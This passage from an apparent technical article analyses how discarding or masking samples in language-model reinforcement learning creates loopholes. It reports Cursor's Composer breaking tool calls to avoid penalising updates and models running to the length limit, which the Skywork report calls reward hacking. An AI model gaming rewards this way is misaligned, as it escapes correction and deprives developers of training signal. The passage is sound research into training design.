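|---|---|---|
| Malformed call, dropped | 0 | +0.054 |
| Malformed call, dropped | Mean of the kept samples | 0 |
| Malformed call, kept with reward −1 | Any | −0.036 |
| Clarifying question, kept with reward 0 | Any | +0.054 |

The push toward malformed calls vanishes if the baseline is the average reward of the kept samples for the same task. If the baseline is an average over many tasks, training would still favour malformed calls on the harder ones. Jackson and colleagues don't say which baseline Cursor uses, but a live request normally gets only one response, which rules out GRPO's comparison of several responses to the same prompt.

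The last row is a simple model of Composer's clarifying questions. These questions stay in the data and earn more reward than the average attempt, so no baseline can remove the push toward asking them. The developers have to change the reward instead.

On nearly hopeless tasks, scoring malformed calls as failures gives the model little incentive to make an honest attempt instead. If an attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the update is $-0.18s$, which is only −0.0018 at a 1% success rate.

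### Is this an incentive to influence updates?

Training arguably does give the model an incentive over its own updates here. The broken call becomes more likely because of how the pipeline handles its data, and the behaviour removes the evidence that would have corrected it. The user was presumably no happier with a broken call than with a failed attempt, but that reaction never affected the update. The effect also reinforces itself, because as attempts at hard tasks become rarer, training has less data for improving at them.

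But the broken call gets no credit for any of these later effects. The update in the example would still be +0.054 if the missing sample made later versions of the model much better or much worse. Credit doesn't cross the update boundary, so by that test the incentive to influence later updates stays hidden.

If the developers instead kept every malformed call and gave it a reward equal to the baseline, the expected update would be identical, even though every sample would be used in training. Dropping a malformed call therefore has the same effect as giving it the baseline reward, so the fault is better described as an error in the reward.

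Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the loophole and broke its calls deliberately. The example shows that the behaviour doesn't require insight or intent, since a policy with two table entries would learn it too. A fully myopic learner would as well, so shortening the horizon over which training assigns credit wouldn't help, and the developers have to change the rule for discarding data instead.

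### Answers that run out of space

Language model responses are most often left out of the loss because they reached the length limit before giving an answer. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely copied training recipe, argues that scoring these responses as failures penalises sound reasoning for being long. Leaving them out raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. But it also lets the model avoid a low reward by writing until it reaches the limit.

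The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test. It compares three ways of treating truncated answers when training a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The middle column below shows the results of the calculation from the Composer example, assuming that 40% of answers reach the limit and half of the others are correct. The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

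| Treatment of truncated answers | Calculated push towards truncation | Measured share of truncated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with reward 0 | −0.12 | Fell |
| Masked, but counted in the group's baseline | −0.048 | In between |
| Masked and left out of the baseline | 0 | Rose steadily |

The calculation gets the order right, but it predicts no change in the third case, where the share rose. In that case, accuracy on the finished answers also rose while overall accuracy fell. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking".

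A likely explanation is that the push is zero only on average. A model can often tell partway through an answer that it is going badly. Suppose half of the answers to a problem start well and would succeed 30% of the time, half start badly and would succeed 10% of the time, and 10% of each kind reach the limit. Then 20% of the finished answers are correct. With this as the baseline, the update towards running on is $0.09 \times (0.2 - 0.1) = +0.009$ after a bad start and −0.009 after a good one.

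These cancel at first, but as the bad starts drop out of the data, the baseline rises towards 30%. This strengthens the push to run on after a bad start and weakens the push to finish after a good one. If the model can treat the two cases separately, the truncated share rises from 10% to about half, accuracy on finished answers rises from 20% to nearly 30%, and overall accuracy falls from 18% to 15% or less. All three changes are in the direction the Skywork team measured, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

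The Skywork team decided against masking. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, where answers rarely get cut off, all three models were equally accurate, and the one trained without masking used fewer tokens. *PAEC* (2026) also gave truncated answers no reward, and the share of answers that were truncated fell from about a tenth during training.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, varied how many truncated answers to mask when training models to write code. With more masking, answers grew longer and lost variety faster, and they ended up closer to the length limit. Performance rose quickly and then declined. Their method masks only a random portion of the truncated answers, and never masks one whose last 128 tokens repeat the 128 before. Repetition is probably the easiest way to reach the limit, so the second rule stops the model from avoiding a penalty that way.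 Training was more stable and final results were better than when masking all truncated answers or none.

*Part I* (2025) found that as training progressed, a growing share of the overlong answers from instruction-tuned models was repetitive text that never ended. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small-scale tests for Composer 2, and notes that *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found masking made answers grow too quickly.

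Other results favour discarding samples. In *Logics-STEM* (2026), training accuracy and response length collapsed early when the developers removed two filters at once, one for overlong answers and one for very easy and very hard problems. The experiment therefore doesn't show which removal caused the collapse.

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve maths problems over several turns of writing and running code. They discarded every attempt that contained a *void turn*, meaning a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Without this filter, the gradients repeatedly exploded. They also argue that penalising a whole attempt for a late breakdown discourages the good reasoning before it. A void turn exempts an attempt from training, much as a broken call did for Composer, yet training stayed stable and the model improved substantially. The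 loophole may matter less when rewards are compared within a prompt, or when the model often succeeds if it tries.

### Which failures to leave out

Developers still need to discard some samples. If a server crashes while testing a program, the result contains no information about the program, and scoring it as a failure would teach the model to avoid that kind of task.

*iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a model for designing chips and writing GPU code, uses a fixed list of infrastructure faults to limit which responses can be discarded. When one of these faults occurs, the system retries the test. If there is still no verdict, it leaves the response out of both the group's average and the loss. Any failure not on the list counts against the model, and the run stops if too many verdicts are missing.

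The rule works to the extent that the model can't cause the listed faults. The model probably can't cause dropped service requests, but it might cause simulation timeouts, because a badly written design could make the simulator hang.

*VeriGraph* (2026) instead masks any attempt in which the agent never submits an answer or makes no successful tool call, both of which the agent controls. The stated reason is to stop the policy "from imitating its own malformed rollouts" early in training. But a policy gradient reinforces a sample only if its advantage is positive, so a malformed attempt with a below-average reward would become less likely if it stayed in the data.

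*SynPlanResearch-R1* masks attempts that run out of tokens or turns, but ends an attempt at the first malformed call and scores it as a format violation. A model therefore can't avoid an update by making malformed calls, as Composer did, but it can still avoid one by running out of tokens or turns, as in the Skywork experiment.

### Groups with equal rewards

*DAPO* also discards whole groups. If the responses to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect, it drops that prompt and samples others until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%.

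Discarding a whole group whose responses all received the same reward doesn't give the model a comparable way to avoid an update. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, such a group contributes no gradient anyway, and a failed response in a mixed group keeps its negative advantage. Refilling the batch makes the update larger without changing its average direction.

Comparing responses within small groups biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, because very hard and very easy ones seldom produce mixed groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for this bias, but the groups the filter drops would have taught the model nothing, so the bias is the same without it.

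The filter's main drawback is the extra computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. If the loss also includes a term that doesn't depend on the advantage, such as a separate KL penalty, dropping a group removes that term's effect on those prompts too. *DAPO* has no KL penalty, so it avoids this side effect.

When a group of responses to the same prompt all earn equal rewards, a habit can persist whether or not developers discard the group. Once the model solves a problem every time, training no longer distinguishes a concise solution from a rambling one. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) notes that more prompts reach this point as models improve. Its method cuts some responses short and scores them again, so that rewards differ within some of these groups.

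### Clipping

PPO's clipping also removes samples from the update, but it doesn't prevent failed actions from being corrected, because a failed action drops out only after it has become 20% less likely. If other updates have made the action more likely, its full penalty remains. Xue and colleagues point out that the probability ratio has no upper limit in this case, which is one source of their exploding gradients.

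Clipping slows the growth of rare alternatives, while an action already at 90% probability faces no effective limit. In *DAPO*'s measurements, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%. Raising the limit on relative growth from 20% to 28% per round kept the model's answers more varied and was followed by a two-point gain on AIME. With the higher limit, the climb from 1% to 50% would take about 16 rounds instead of 22.

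The higher limit doesn't always help. When Du and colleagues tried it on answers written in segments by successive versions of a model, the randomness of the model's choices grew out of control. They got better results when they treated every segment as if the current version had written it than when they corrected each segment for the version that wrote it. Treating the segments this way made every ratio 1, so nothing was clipped. But it also removed the importance weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

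Du and colleagues also tested discarding successes during training. They masked every token to which the model gave a probability of at least 99% in correct answers, but kept such tokens in wrong answers. Confident choices could then be penalized but not rewarded. In all three models they tested, the model's choices grew more random throughout training, whereas they had grown less random without the mask. Du and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when randomness drops below a target.
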